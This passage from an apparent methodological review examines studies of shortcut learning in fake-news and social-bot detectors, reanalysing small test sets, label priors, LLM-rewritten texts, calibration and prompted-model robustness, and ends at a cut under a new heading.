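### How much the small tests can show

Of the 64 test sets, 22 have 20 texts or fewer. When split by style, COCO and Celebrity have only two texts each, so DeBERTa's increase on COCO from 50 to 100 percent comes from a single text.

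When Twitter16 is split by sentiment, the test set has eight texts. The control got six right and the detector trained on the reversed split got two, so accuracy fell from 75 to 25 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 41 to 93 percent and 7 to 59 percent, overlap. When Gossipcop is split by perplexity, the control got 34 of 43 texts right and the other detector got 11. Those intervals, 65 to 89 percent and 15 to 40 percent, do not overlap.

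Both detectors judged the same texts, so we can also count the answers that changed from right to wrong and subtract those that changed from wrong to right. On Twitter16 this net change is four texts. Even if no answers changed from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided one time in eight. On Gossipcop the net change is 23 texts, which chance would produce less than one time in a thousand, regardless of how many answers changed in each direction.

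Wan and colleagues ran each detector five times and reported the best result. On small tests, this makes lucky scores more likely to be reported, although they describe it as a guard against randomness. A detector that guesses on eight texts gets six or more right in about 14 percent of runs, but the best of five independent runs reaches that level 54 percent of the time. The practice also favors detectors whose results vary more between runs. However, the largest falls are harder to dismiss as bad luck, because 25.6 percent on Gossipcop was the best of five runs.

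### Do the tests contain both classes?

Across the 16 datasets, the test sets for sentiment, style and topic are broadly the size one would expect if each had only fakes, all from one cell. Wan and colleagues, however, describe every test set as combining real texts from one cell with fakes from another. They generally put a fifth of the data in the test set. For Streaming-Misinfo by topic, the two conflicting cells have 271 fakes and 229 real texts, so a fifth would be 100 texts, but the test set has 45, about a fifth of a single cell. COCO by sentiment has 50 test texts, and a fifth of its 256 negative fakes is 51. Kaggle1 by style has 63, and a fifth of its 306 neutral fakes is 61.

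The scores also suggest that some test sets contain only one class. With an ordinary split, BERT scored 54.5 percent on Streaming-Misinfo, barely better than guessing, but its four controls on that dataset scored 11.5, 98.9, 22.2 and 100 percent. CMTR, another detector, scored 57.0 percent on NQ-Misinfo with an ordinary split. On the 92 texts of the style test, however, its control scored 100 percent and the detector trained on the reversed split scored 0. Such extremes are easy to reach if all the test texts have the same label, because a detector that always gives one answer then scores either 0 or 100 percent.

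Wan and colleagues prompted Mistral, a language model, without training it on any of the datasets, so the re-split cannot have taught it a shortcut. Yet it labelled only one of the 40 texts in the style test correctly, compared with 43.0 percent of an ordinary Gossipcop test set. The style test contains only fakes, so if Mistral usually labels celebrity stories as true, that would explain its low score.

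The paper gives no class counts for the test sets, so this remains an inference. If it is right, the reported accuracies are recall on fakes, and the detectors' performance on the conflicting real texts is unknown. A score far below 50 percent would also no longer point to a shortcut, because the detector may just label most texts "real".

Some training sets don't match the description either. Kaggle2 split by style has 631 training and validation texts, but the two cells that should supply them hold only 268, while the other two hold 732. For style, the pairing was therefore probably reversed, with subjective fakes and neutral real texts in training. AntiVax split by sentiment has 137 training and validation texts from cells that hold 118, so at least 19 must have come from elsewhere.

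### When the share of fakes changes

Wan and colleagues balanced the labels in most datasets as a whole but not within the cells. This matters most when Streaming-Misinfo is split by style. Under the stated coding, the training cells have 440 neutral fakes and 66 subjective real statements, while the test cells have 60 fakes and 434 real statements. A detector that always answered "fake" would be right 87 percent of the time in training and 12 percent in the test, without using style. DeBERTa scored 14.1 percent. If the pairing ran the other way, the training cells would have 434 real statements and 60 fakes, and a detector that always answered "real" would fail in the same way.

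This problem is worst on datasets from which detectors can learn little else. DeBERTa barely beats guessing on Streaming-Misinfo, so when seven in eight training texts have the same label, it is hard for the model to do better than giving every text that label.

The style results as a whole fit this explanation. The table below lists ten datasets by the share of fakes in the training cells. These shares are calculated from the paper's counts and assume that subjective fakes and neutral real texts were used for training. The table leaves out the other six datasets, which have fewer than ten test texts or scores that stayed at 98 percent or more.

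| Dataset, split by style | Fakes in training cells (%) | Test texts | Control (%) | Reversed split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Misinfo | 8 | 92 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Streaming-Misinfo | 12 | 92 | 97.8 | 14.1 |
| Twitter16 | 45 | 17 | 88.2 | 41.2 |
| RumourEval | 46 | 10 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Pheme | 54 | 41 | 85.4 | 70.7 |
| Twitter15 | 54 | 32 | 90.6 | 62.5 |
| Gossipcop | 72 | 40 | 82.5 | 70.0 |
| MultiLingual | 74 | 27 | 63.0 | 92.6 |
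| Politifact | 87 | 14 | 92.9 | 85.7 |
| Tianchi | 87 | 14 | 71.4 | 92.9 |

The two collapses happened where the training data had few fakes, and the two rises where it had many. If the tests contain only fakes, a change in the detector's usual answer would produce this pattern. All five trained detectors improved on both MultiLingual and Tianchi. The share of fakes in training explains these gains better than Wan and colleagues' suggestion that scores sometimes rise because a surface feature happens to correlate with the true label. Subjective texts are almost equally common among the fake and real texts in both datasets (415 fake and 437 real in Tianchi, 382 fake and 365 real in MultiLingual).

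Style still seems to affect accuracy. In the four datasets where fakes make up about half the training cells, the control classified 85 of 100 test texts correctly, while the detector trained on the reversed split classified 61 correctly. On Gossipcop, accuracy fell even though the training set favored the answer "fake".

The same calculation weakens the sentiment results. Pheme's training cells have 39 positive fakes and 144 negative real texts, so only 21 percent are fakes. If its test has both classes in the stated proportions, a detector that labels every text "real" would score 32 percent, close to DeBERTa's 31.0. If the test has only fakes, that detector would score zero. Either way, much of DeBERTa's fall from 89.7 percent could have nothing to do with sentiment.

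In Twitter16, FakeNews, Tianchi and Kaggle2, fakes make up 41 to 54 percent of the training cells for sentiment. On these datasets, the control classified 74 of 82 test texts correctly (90 percent), and the other detector 66 (80 percent). These figures exclude AntiVax because the origin of some of its training texts is unclear.

### Perplexity and the other detectors

The perplexity splits avoid the problem because they divide each dataset at the median, which keeps the label prior at one half when the dataset is balanced. Suppose a dataset has 500 fake and 500 real texts, and k of the fakes are in the upper half for perplexity. The upper half then has 500 − k real texts, and the lower half has 500 − k fakes. These two cells form the training set, so it is balanced whatever k is. The test set is also balanced, with k texts in each cell.

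This holds for 12 of the 16 datasets, whose perplexity tests have 557 texts in total. Adding up the correct answers in those tests gives the following results for the five trained detectors:

| Detector | Control (%) | Reversed split (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 84 | 57 | 27 |
| BERT | 84 | 57 | 27 |
| CMTR | 82 | 59 | 23 |
| DISC | 84 | 60 | 24 |
| CATCH | 79 | 64 | 15 |

DeBERTa is close to guessing on NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, but leaving them out changes its scores only to 85 and 62 percent. This is the best evidence in the study that the pairing itself harms detectors. If the tests have only fakes, the detectors missed many more of the fakes whose perplexity differed from that of the training fakes. But perplexity may not be the feature they used. Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the language model has less context for each word, so the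 split may also have reversed how length goes with the labels.

Wan and colleagues chose three debiasing methods, CMTR, DISC and CATCH, which are meant to reduce reliance on incidental features. CMTR summarizes a text before classifying it. DISC comes from research on graphs and tries to separate the parts of a graph that determine its label from those that only correlate with it. CATCH does something similar for text and was designed to detect hate speech across platforms. Only CATCH's performance fell clearly less than that of the two ordinary detectors, and CATCH also had the weakest control result.

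The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. When Gossipcop was split by perplexity, CMTR classified just one fewer text correctly, falling from 65.1 to 62.8 percent, while DeBERTa lost more than half its correct answers. When FakeNews was split by perplexity, CMTR fell from 93.8 to 3.1 percent (one correct text out of 32), while DeBERTa fell only from 100 to 96.9 percent. Which detector best resists a reversal seems to depend as much on the dataset as on the method.

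All five results come from small training sets, and a detector whose encoder also adapts to the task could behave differently.

### Similar distributions and causes

Wan and colleagues also compare how often each indicator occurs in fake and real texts. In Pheme, for instance, 151 fake texts and 144 real ones have negative sentiment. They take this similarity as a sign that the indicators are not causally linked to authenticity and that detectors should therefore not rely on them.

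The comparison can't establish this conclusion, although it is plausible. Equal rates show only that the indicator doesn't predict the label by itself in that sample. It could still matter in combination with other features, as the word "not" does in Eisenstein's example of balanced reviews. How researchers choose texts can also remove a difference that exists elsewhere, or create one that doesn't. Unequal rates don't establish a cause either. AntiVax has 239 negative fake texts and 56 negative real ones, but that doesn't mean a negative tone makes a claim about vaccines false.

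Similar rates also weaken the claim that the datasets already contain these shortcuts. The rule "negative means fake" is right for 223 of the 406 Pheme texts with a clear sentiment (55 percent), so a detector trained on an ordinary sample would gain little from it. The reversed split raises the agreement rate to 100 percent, although in the opposite direction. It therefore shows how a detector behaves once researchers have created a strong pairing, but not that a detector trained on Pheme as it stands relies on sentiment.

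A few datasets already have strong pairings between surface features and labels. In AntiVax, the rule "negative means fake" is right for 80 percent of the texts with a clear sentiment. In Kaggle1, "neutral means fake" is right for 765 of 1,000 texts, while in Kaggle2 the opposite rule, "subjective means fake", is right for 732. A detector that relied only on the style rule from one Kaggle dataset would do badly on the other. This makes style a possible shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, whatever its causal role.

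Yet the reversals lowered DeBERTa's scores little in these three datasets. Its score stayed at 98.4 percent on Kaggle1 and 88.9 percent on Kaggle2 when they were split by style, and fell from 96.1 to 90.2 percent on AntiVax when it was split by sentiment. The Kaggle2 test has only nine texts, but Kaggle1's has 63 and AntiVax's has 51. DeBERTa scores between 93 and 99 percent on all three datasets with an ordinary split, so a rule that is right three-quarters or four-fifths of the time would have helped it little.

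### The same design with social bots

*Bot Meets Shortcut* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to detectors of social bots, which are automated accounts that imitate people. The label is "bot" or "human", and the indicators are the sentiment, emotion, topic and human values expressed in a user's posts. The study excluded users from an indicator's split if they did not clearly fit either of its two categories.

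For sentiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a detector on positive bots and negative humans, then scored it on two tests. The reversed test has negative bots and positive humans, and the uncorrelated test has users from all four combinations of class and sentiment. They scored a control trained on balanced data on the same tests. The reversed test includes both classes, and the uncorrelated test measures the effect of removing the pairing without reversing it, which fixes two weaknesses of the misinformation study.

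One of their detectors feeds the output of RoBERTa, without adjusting it, to a small classifier. Its accuracy on three standard bot datasets, split by sentiment, was:

| Dataset | Control, reversed test (%) | Control, uncorrelated test (%) | Paired training, reversed test (%) | Paired training, uncorrelated test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 94.5 | 95.5 | 56.5 | 78.0 |
| Cresci-2017 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 28.7 | 62.5 |
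| Twibot-20 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 52.3 |

The detector scored 52.3 percent on the uncorrelated Twibot-20 test. If that test has equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting users, the score is the average of A_agree and A_conflict. The reversed test gives A_conflict as 5.1 percent, so A_agree must be about 2 × 52.3 − 5.1 = 99.5 percent. With a gap of 94 points, the detector was following sentiment almost without exception rather than guessing. The gap is about 68 points on Cresci-2017 and 43 on Cresci-2015. For the controls it is never more than about 3 points, so the conflicting users were not inherently much harder to classify.

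The gap is largest on Twibot-20, where the control is weakest. The detector classified only about 68 percent of users correctly when trained on balanced data, so it had little besides sentiment to rely on. On Cresci-2015, other signals were strong enough to limit the drop in performance. The topic shortcut lowered scores only slightly there, to 94.1 percent on the reversed test and 96.2 percent on the uncorrelated one, compared with 98.5 and 97.3 percent for the control.

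Across the three datasets and four indicators, the RoBERTa detector's accuracy fell by an average of 50 percent relative to the control on tests that completely reversed the correlation between indicator and label, and by 17 percent on tests that removed it. The 17 percent figure is closer to what a detector would lose in a setting where the indicator didn't help predict the label. Zheng and colleagues also tested a detector that uses the links between accounts as well as their posts. Over both kinds of test, its accuracy fell by an average of 30 percent relative to the control, compared with 33 percent for the text-based detector, so the extra information gave it little protection.

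## Rewriting texts to plant a shortcut and then reverse it

A re-split can only rearrange existing texts. If a dataset has few fake texts with a calm tone, the test set will be small, and if the combinations of label and indicator are uneven in size, the proportion of fake texts may change. The other half of TruthOverTricks, which Wan and colleagues call "extrinsic shortcut injection", avoids both problems by having a language model write the missing versions. Every text then exists with each value of the indicator, so the researchers can choose which version to use.

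### Two versions of every text

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rewrote both fake and real texts. For three "explicit" properties, the instructions named the desired result: positive or negative sentiment, formal or informal tone, and simple or complex word choice. For two "implicit" properties, the instructions described an author to imitate, who was young or old for one property and male or female for the other.

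Wan and colleagues also had the model paraphrase texts, make them more convincing or turn them into full news items, without naming a property to change. They took these general instructions from earlier research in which the model rewrote only misinformation. They rewrote both classes because otherwise any trace of machine writing would reveal the label.

An ordinary random split would divide a dataset of 500 fake and 500 real texts, for example, into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. In one run, the detector trains on fake texts rewritten with positive sentiment and real texts rewritten with negative sentiment, and the test reverses this pairing. Another run swaps the sentiments, and Wan and colleagues report the average of the two runs. General rewriting produces three versions of each text, so there are six ways to give the fake texts one version and the real texts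 another. Every run is a full reversal, with p = 1 and q = 0.

Rewriting leaves each text in the set where the random split put it, so the share of fakes in training and test stays about the same. On a balanced dataset, a detector that always gives one answer scores about 50 percent, whereas in some of the re-splits it could score 12 or 87 percent. The test sets are also larger, with 63 to 200 texts (a fifth of each dataset) compared with 2 to 92 after re-splitting. Because the test texts are a random sample, there is no reason to expect them to be harder than the training texts. The two versions of a text also approximate X(z) and X(z′), the pair that Veitch and colleagues' definition of counterfactual invariance requires and ordinary data lacks.

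One weakness of the comparison is that the baseline detector is trained and tested only on the original texts, not on machine-written ones. A proper matched control would be trained on rewritten texts in which both classes had the same mix of sentiments. Two other results, described below, partly address this weakness.

### Did the rewriting work?

To check word choice, Wan and colleagues looked up how often each word occurs in a very large collection of documents. The complex versions used much rarer words, such as "airliner" where a simple version had "plane". To check sentiment, they ran the classifier from their re-splits on the rewritten Pheme texts and found that many more of them now had the requested sentiment. For example, a tweet claiming to show a shark on a Texas freeway became a "fin-tastic surprise" in the positive version and "absolutely disgusting" in the negative one.

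Three experts judged tone, word choice, age and gender. For each property, they saw 50 pairs of versions and picked, for instance, the one with the more complex words, or said they were unsure. Cohen's kappa measures how well their choices matched the model's instructions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.902 for the explicit properties, of which the experts judged only tone and word choice.

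Wan and colleagues report an average of 0.035 for age and gender. The six individual values in their appendix average about 0.009, but either figure means that the experts could not tell the versions apart. For example, a headline about the National Guard in the Virgin Islands is almost identical in its "male" and "female" versions. On the paper's similarity measure, the two versions of a text score 0.92 for age and 0.93 for gender, compared with 0.62 to 0.69 for the other kinds of rewriting.

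Llama 3 often refused to rewrite misinformation when asked to imitate an author. A refusal left in the dataset would mark a text as fake in both the training and test sets. The trained detectors' scores on the imitation texts show no obvious sign that refusals helped detection.

### Did it keep the facts?

Each rewritten text keeps its original label, so the rewriting must not turn a true claim into a false one or the reverse. The rewritten texts were much closer to their originals in wording and meaning than randomly paired texts were. On its own, this is weak evidence that the labels still hold, because changing one number or dropping a "not" can reverse a claim's truth while barely affecting its similarity score.

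In the more direct human check, three experts judged whether the texts in each of 200 pairs described the same fact. They were right 91.2 percent of the time on average. But only 100 pairs matched an original with its rewritten version, and the other 100 were random mismatches, which are presumably easy to recognize. The experts made 12, 26 and 15 mistakes. If all of these mistakes were on the pairs of originals and rewrites, each expert thought that between 12 and 26 of the 100 rewritten texts no longer described the same fact.

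Labels are most doubtful after general rewriting. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a news item adds many invented details, and that asking for a more convincing text sometimes does too. A one-sentence report of the siege at a Sydney café became an article with eyewitness accounts and a starting time, neither of which was in the original. If the original was true, the label "real" no longer fits the whole article.

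Such errors blur the labels, which would push a detector's accuracy toward 50 percent. They can't push it far below that.

Wan and colleagues also trained and tested detectors on the rewritten texts without a planted shortcut, and accuracy changed little. A detector that relied on topic would do just as well on texts whose claims had changed, so this result doesn't prove their claim that rewriting preserved the facts. It is more useful as a substitute for the missing control, because it shows that detectors can classify machine-written texts about as well as the originals when no planted pairing misleads them.

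### Accuracy far below guessing

The average accuracy over all 16 datasets, in percent, was:

| Property | BERT | DeBERTa | CMTR | DISC | CATCH | Mistral (prompted) | Llama 3 (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 78.1 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| General rewriting | 17.3 | 11.2 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.6 | 54.8 |
| Sentiment | 9.1 | 19.2 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 17.0 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
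| Tone | 8.8 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 14.9 | 54.3 | 56.4 |
| Word choice | 7.0 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 16.1 | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| Author's age | 73.4 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 54.5 | 53.8 |
| Author's gender | 74.3 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

When word choice was the planted shortcut, DeBERTa classified 6.4 percent of the test texts correctly. The rule "complex words mean fake" (or "simple words mean fake", in the other run) was always right in training and always wrong in the test, so a detector that always followed it would score 0, and one that usually followed it would score a little more. Always giving the same answer would score about 50 percent on most of these datasets, so a change in the label prior can't explain this result, although it could explain the results for some of the re-splits.

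Inverting all of DeBERTa's answers would give 93.6 percent, well above the 80.2 percent it scored on the original texts, so the planted property was easier to detect than whatever it had used before. On NQ-Misinfo, the dataset of short factual statements, DeBERTa could hardly tell true statements from false ones in the original texts, scoring 66.0 percent. With word choice planted, it scored 2.2 percent because it could tell simple words from complex ones almost without fail.

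The age and gender results act as an accidental control. The same model rewrote the same texts, and the researchers paired and reversed the versions in the same way, but the versions barely differed, and DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only about 6 points. Machine rewriting and the reversed design therefore do not make accuracy collapse unless the detector can recognize the planted property.

A strong natural signal did not reliably stop a detector from relying on a planted shortcut. DeBERTa scored 99.0 percent on the original texts of FakeNews, Kaggle1 and Kaggle2, but 15.6, 58.0 and 74.2 percent respectively when sentiment was planted. Its average for sentiment was 19.2 percent, and would be 10 percent without Politifact and the two Kaggle datasets. On Kaggle2, its score fell to 11.2 percent when tone was planted instead. The natural signal was available with both sentiment and tone, so the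 difference probably depends on how easily the classifier can get each property from DeBERTa's output.

The three debiasing methods hardly helped. CATCH did best on tone and word choice, but it still got about 85 percent of the test texts wrong. This is unsurprising because the training sets contained no conflicting examples. These scores are the best of five runs, so typical results were no better.

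A detector may rely on a feature other than the planted property, such as length. A news item is much longer than a paraphrase of a tweet, and formal versions can be longer than informal ones. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports that text length works as a shortcut in fake news and sarcasm detection, including in Urdu, and recommends checking that a detector's accuracy does not depend mainly on length. The same check would help here, especially for general rewriting, where the instructions don't specify a property.

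### What happens during training

Wan and colleagues ran four further tests to find out what the detectors had learned. They trained DeBERTa on texts with a planted property from AntiVax, the dataset of tweets about Covid vaccines, and its test accuracy fell as training went on.

They describe this as overfitting to the shortcut. In Geirhos and colleagues' terms it is not overfitting, because the rule also works on new texts that pair labels and surface features as the training set does. More training makes the detector better at relying on this pairing, which is reversed in the test. Stopping early would limit the damage, but a developer watching validation accuracy would see no reason to stop, because the validation set has the same pairing as the training set.

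### Does the detector really read sentiment?

Another test shows that the detectors learned sentiment itself, at least in part. Wan and colleagues took DeBERTa detectors trained on texts with planted sentiment and ran them on two sentiment datasets unrelated to misinformation, using 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts from each. Although the detectors had seen only the labels "real" and "fake", training improved their ability to separate positive texts from negative ones by "up to 26.7%".

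The paper doesn't specify whether the 26.7 percent gain is relative or in percentage points. Its other percentages suggest a relative gain. For example, it reports BERT's fall from 90.5 percent on AntiVax to 54.5 percent on Streaming-Misinfo as 39.8 percent, which is the relative change. If the detector began near 50 percent, as one would expect before training, a relative gain of 26.7 percent would bring it to about 63 percent, while a gain of 26.7 points would bring it to about 77 percent.

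The difference matters for Wan and colleagues' claim that the detectors become reasonable sentiment classifiers, since 63 percent is a modest score for a two-way choice. Still, a detector that relied only on length or some other by-product of Llama 3's rewriting would be unlikely to produce either result. The test covers only sentiment, so it doesn't show what the detectors used when the planted property was tone or word choice.

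### Confidence and calibration

The planted properties also made the detectors more confident while their accuracy fell, and their expected calibration error rose sharply. Much of that rise follows from the drop in accuracy alone. A detector with two labels always has at least 50 percent confidence in its prediction, so if it is right 6.4 percent of the time, its calibration error must be at least 43.6 points. The increase in confidence is more informative. When one feature fits every training label, the training objective keeps rewarding greater certainty, and that certainty carries over to the test.

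Calibration would not warn a developer about a shortcut if all their data paired labels with surface features the same way the training data did. Bihani and Rayz (2025) studied this problem in *The Reliability Paradox* by fine-tuning five pretrained models, including BERT and DeBERTa, on eight classification tasks such as sentiment and news topics. Fine-tuning made the models more confident in both right and wrong answers. The researchers counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if any of the three words that influenced it most was among the 5 percent of words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset. By this measure, every model relied on shortcuts for more than half of its predictions on every task.

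They conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results support this only on some tasks. When the models judged whether sentences were grammatical, BERT relied on shortcuts most often (67 percent of predictions) and had the lowest calibration error (0.11). When they classified questions by type, BERT again relied on shortcuts most often (97 percent) but had by far the highest calibration error (0.39). The measure also counts "awesome" as a shortcut in a favorable review, though many people would call it evidence. None of the tasks involved misinformation. A safer conclusion is that good calibration on an ordinary test doesn't rule out a shortcut, as the earlier worked example with tone and content showed.

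### How strong does the pairing have to be?

Like the re-splits, the main experiments pair labels perfectly with surface features, so they show what detectors can learn but don't measure how much detectors rely on the weaker pairings in ordinary data.

Wan and colleagues' remaining test comes closest to answering that question. They kept the AntiVax test set fixed and gave a share α of the training and validation texts the same pairing of label and planted property as the test set. At α = 0 the reversal is complete, and at α = 1 training and test match. In this report's notation, p = 1 − α and q = 0. DeBERTa's accuracy rose steeply with α, approaching 100 percent for most planted properties but not for age and gender.

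At α = 1, DeBERTa scores higher than the 93.0 percent it reached on the original AntiVax texts. A random split of such a dataset would make the detector look excellent, although much of its accuracy would come from the planted property.

This experiment is most useful at small α, where the planted property is a strong but imperfect guide to the label. The log-odds calculation from the worked example predicts what an ideal detector would do there. Suppose the natural features of AntiVax give the right label 93 percent of the time, as they did for DeBERTa, and the planted property is independent of them given the label. Independence is more plausible here than for natural tone because Wan and colleagues chose the planted property by label. The best rule then follows the natural features once α exceeds 0.07, because the planted property is right less than 93 percent of the time.

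In AntiVax, the natural pairing between sentiment and label holds for 80 percent of the texts with a clear sentiment. A planted pairing that strong would have α = 0.2, and reversing sentiment would then not lower an ideal detector's accuracy.

On Streaming-Misinfo, by contrast, DeBERTa scored only 61.5 percent on the original texts, so a planted property would be the better guide once it was right more often than that. These thresholds describe the best possible rule, and a real detector may keep relying on an easy feature even when its accuracy is below the threshold. Running the α experiment on more datasets would show how far below.

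A perfect pairing also makes injection a poor model of an attack, because a forger controls only the forged texts. To reproduce the experiment, someone would also have to set the style of the real news and then reverse both styles after the developer had trained the detector. Wan and colleagues present injection as a practical threat from people who use language models to disguise misinformation, but a more realistic threat is a forger who rewrites new fakes to get past an existing detector. Researchers can study that threat by changing only the test texts.

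### Are prompted language models robust?

Mistral and Llama 3 were asked to judge whether each text was true or false. Their average scores hardly changed, and Wan and colleagues conclude that language models are less prone to superficial correlations and can capture deeper meaning.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because these models weren't trained on the planted pairing. Their accuracy also had little room to fall. Llama 3 scored 58.8 percent on the original texts, 8.8 points above guessing, and 52.6 percent on those with altered sentiment. This 6.2-point drop is small compared with DeBERTa's, but it removed about 70 percent of Llama 3's advantage over guessing.

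Averaging over both pairings hides even a strong bias. A prompted model that called every negative text fake and every positive text real would score 100 percent when the fake texts are negative and the real ones positive, and 0 percent when the pairing is reversed, for an average of 50 percent. The difference between a prompted model's scores on the two pairings would show its reliance on sentiment, but Wan and colleagues report only the average.

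The results for individual datasets are less stable than the overall average. On the ten datasets where Llama 3 initially scored above 50 percent, changing the sentiment lowered its average from 68 to 55 percent. On the other six, the average rose from 43 to 49. Grouping datasets by their initial scores makes some movement toward the middle likely, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall on AntiVax from 74.0 to 50.2 percent on 200 texts. Llama 3 would score near 50 if it followed sentiment, but also if the rewriting made it give the same answer to nearly everything.

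Prompted models may also have biases acquired before they were used as detectors. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) investigates a difference between genres in how often such models call real articles fake. Wan and colleagues found the calibration of prompted models relatively stable, but *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) reports that style changes disrupt it in zero-shot fake news detectors. That study includes Llama 3 and Mistral models of similar size.

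### Fine-tuned models and examples in the prompt

A language model can encounter a planted pairing of label and surface feature in the labelled texts used to fine-tune it or in labelled examples in its prompt. The most relevant recent fine-tuning experiments used related tasks, so they show what could happen in misinformation detection but don't measure it.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted names as shortcuts in a text classifier's training data, then examined the classifier's attention heads, the components that determine which words affect one another. Some heads in the later layers focused on the planted names and produced label information that changed the prediction. Disabling those heads greatly reduced the names' effect and did little harm to the rest of the classification, so the shortcut was concentrated in identifiable parts of the model. A shortcut based on the tone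 of a whole article might be harder to locate than one based on a name, which is a single visible word.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how a generative model could absorb a tone or slant. It considers LoRA, a common and cheap method of fine-tuning that adds a small correction ΔW to the model's existing weights. The correction is roughly proportional to the sum of the gradients gᵢ, the changes that each training example calls for. The paper assumes that each gradient has two parts:

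ΔW ∝ Σ gᵢ = Σ gᵢˢ + Σ gᵢᵀ,

where gᵢˢ pushes the model toward the incidental property and gᵢᵀ contains everything else, including the task. If the way people selected the examples ties the property to the task, the first parts point in similar directions and add up. The paper presents the split into two parts as a modelling assumption, so the account gives a reason to expect shortcuts in fine-tuned models but is not evidence of them in fake news detection.

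*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of a planted pairing, which Wan and colleagues did only on AntiVax. It tested methods for detecting hallucinations, the false answers that a language model makes up. The researchers tied questions about a person's profession to one fixed template with an adjustable probability. Without this tie, a method based on perplexity separated correct answers from hallucinations almost perfectly. As the tie grew stronger, its performance collapsed, and most other methods also got worse. A likely reason is that the language model gave its false answers with confidence, so they no longer looked uncertain. If so, the shortcut was in the language model rather than in the detection method, so this is a different problem from a detector that confuses tone with truth.

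*Collaborative Evolution* (2025) found that a language model detected fake news much better with a few examples in its prompt than with none. Examples with provisional labels, chosen for their relevance to the article, worked better than correctly labelled examples from the training data. Removing the labels made performance somewhat worse. The researchers conclude that the relevance of the examples matters more than the correctness of their labels.

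If they are right, a misleading pairing in the examples might have less influence than the same pairing in training data. But the two kinds of example differed in both relevance and labelling, so the comparison can't separate those effects. It also didn't vary how the labels were paired with tone or style. A direct test would use examples in which all the fakes are angry and all the real texts are calm, then ask for labels on calm fakes and angry real texts. The control would ask for labels on the same texts after examples with both tones in each class.

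A prompt can also introduce a shortcut without any examples. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) compares several ways of instructing a model to detect fake news, including a codebook that describes the language of real news as neutral and professional and that of fake news as sensationalized. With this codebook, the developer instructs the model to treat style as evidence, so a model that follows it will tend to misjudge fake news written in a neutral style and accurate reports written in a sensational one.

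## Changing only the test texts: style, sentiment and machine authorship

To imitate such a forger, researchers train a detector on ordinary data and then have a language model rewrite only the test articles. Unlike TruthOverTricks, this method adds no shortcut to the training data, so a fall in accuracy after the rewriting suggests that the detector relies on a pairing of labels and surface features that was already there.

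Suppose the rewriting gives every test text the value of the indicator that conflicts with its label, and changes nothing else. The agreement rate in the test drops from q to 0, which takes accuracy down to A_conflict. By the accuracy identity,

fall = q × (A_agree − A_conflict).

A detector with a gap of 20 points loses 16 points if 80 percent of the original test texts were agreeing ones, but only 10 if half were. So a larger drop on one dataset than on another doesn't necessarily mean that the detector relies more on the indicator there.

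The weak point of these tests is the assumption that rewriting changes only the intended feature. Rewriting may also alter facts or leave traces of machine writing that affect the detector. A good control would have the same model rewrite the same texts toward the feature value that agrees with their labels. Neither of the two main studies reports this control for trained detectors.

### Real news in tabloid style, fake news in the style of CNN

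Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested 13 detectors on PolitiFact and GossipCop, the two parts of FakeNewsNet, and on LUN, a collection of reliable news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. GPT-3.5 rewrote the real test articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and the fakes in the style of CNN. The macro F1 scores of six detectors before and after were:

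| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| DeBERTa | 86.3 → 74.6 | 73.8 → 71.0 | 83.7 → 53.3 |
| DualEmo | 87.8 → 72.4 | 75.4 → 69.5 | 81.5 → 56.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (prompted) | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| Llama 2 13B (prompted) | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

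The ten trained detectors lost between 3 and 6 points on GossipCop and between 13 and 32 on LUN. GossipCop covers celebrity gossip in both classes, so style probably separates its labels less well. Wu and colleagues attribute the large falls on LUN to the distinctive styles of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. They also say that LUN's test articles come from publishers absent from the training set, which is hard to reconcile with the random split they describe.

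DualEmo, which adds emotion features to BERT, lost slightly more than BERT on all three datasets. One would expect this if the rewriting reversed emotion along with style, but the differences are small.

RoBERTa scored 52.5 on LUN when GPT-3.5 imitated the *National Enquirer* and 68.3 when it imitated *The Sun*. Replacing CNN with *The New York Times* changed the score by only about one point. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how the real articles are rewritten, which a forger doesn't control.

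On PolitiFact and GossipCop, the prompted language models' scores fell more than those of any trained detector. A detector that gives every text the same label has a macro F1 of 33.3 on a balanced test. Llama 2 scored 25.8 on GossipCop, so it must have misclassified more than half the articles. It was not trained on these datasets, so it probably learned to associate tabloid style with falsehood during its general training. This is evidence against Wan and colleagues' conclusion that prompted models are less prone to superficial correlations.

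### Changing sentiment

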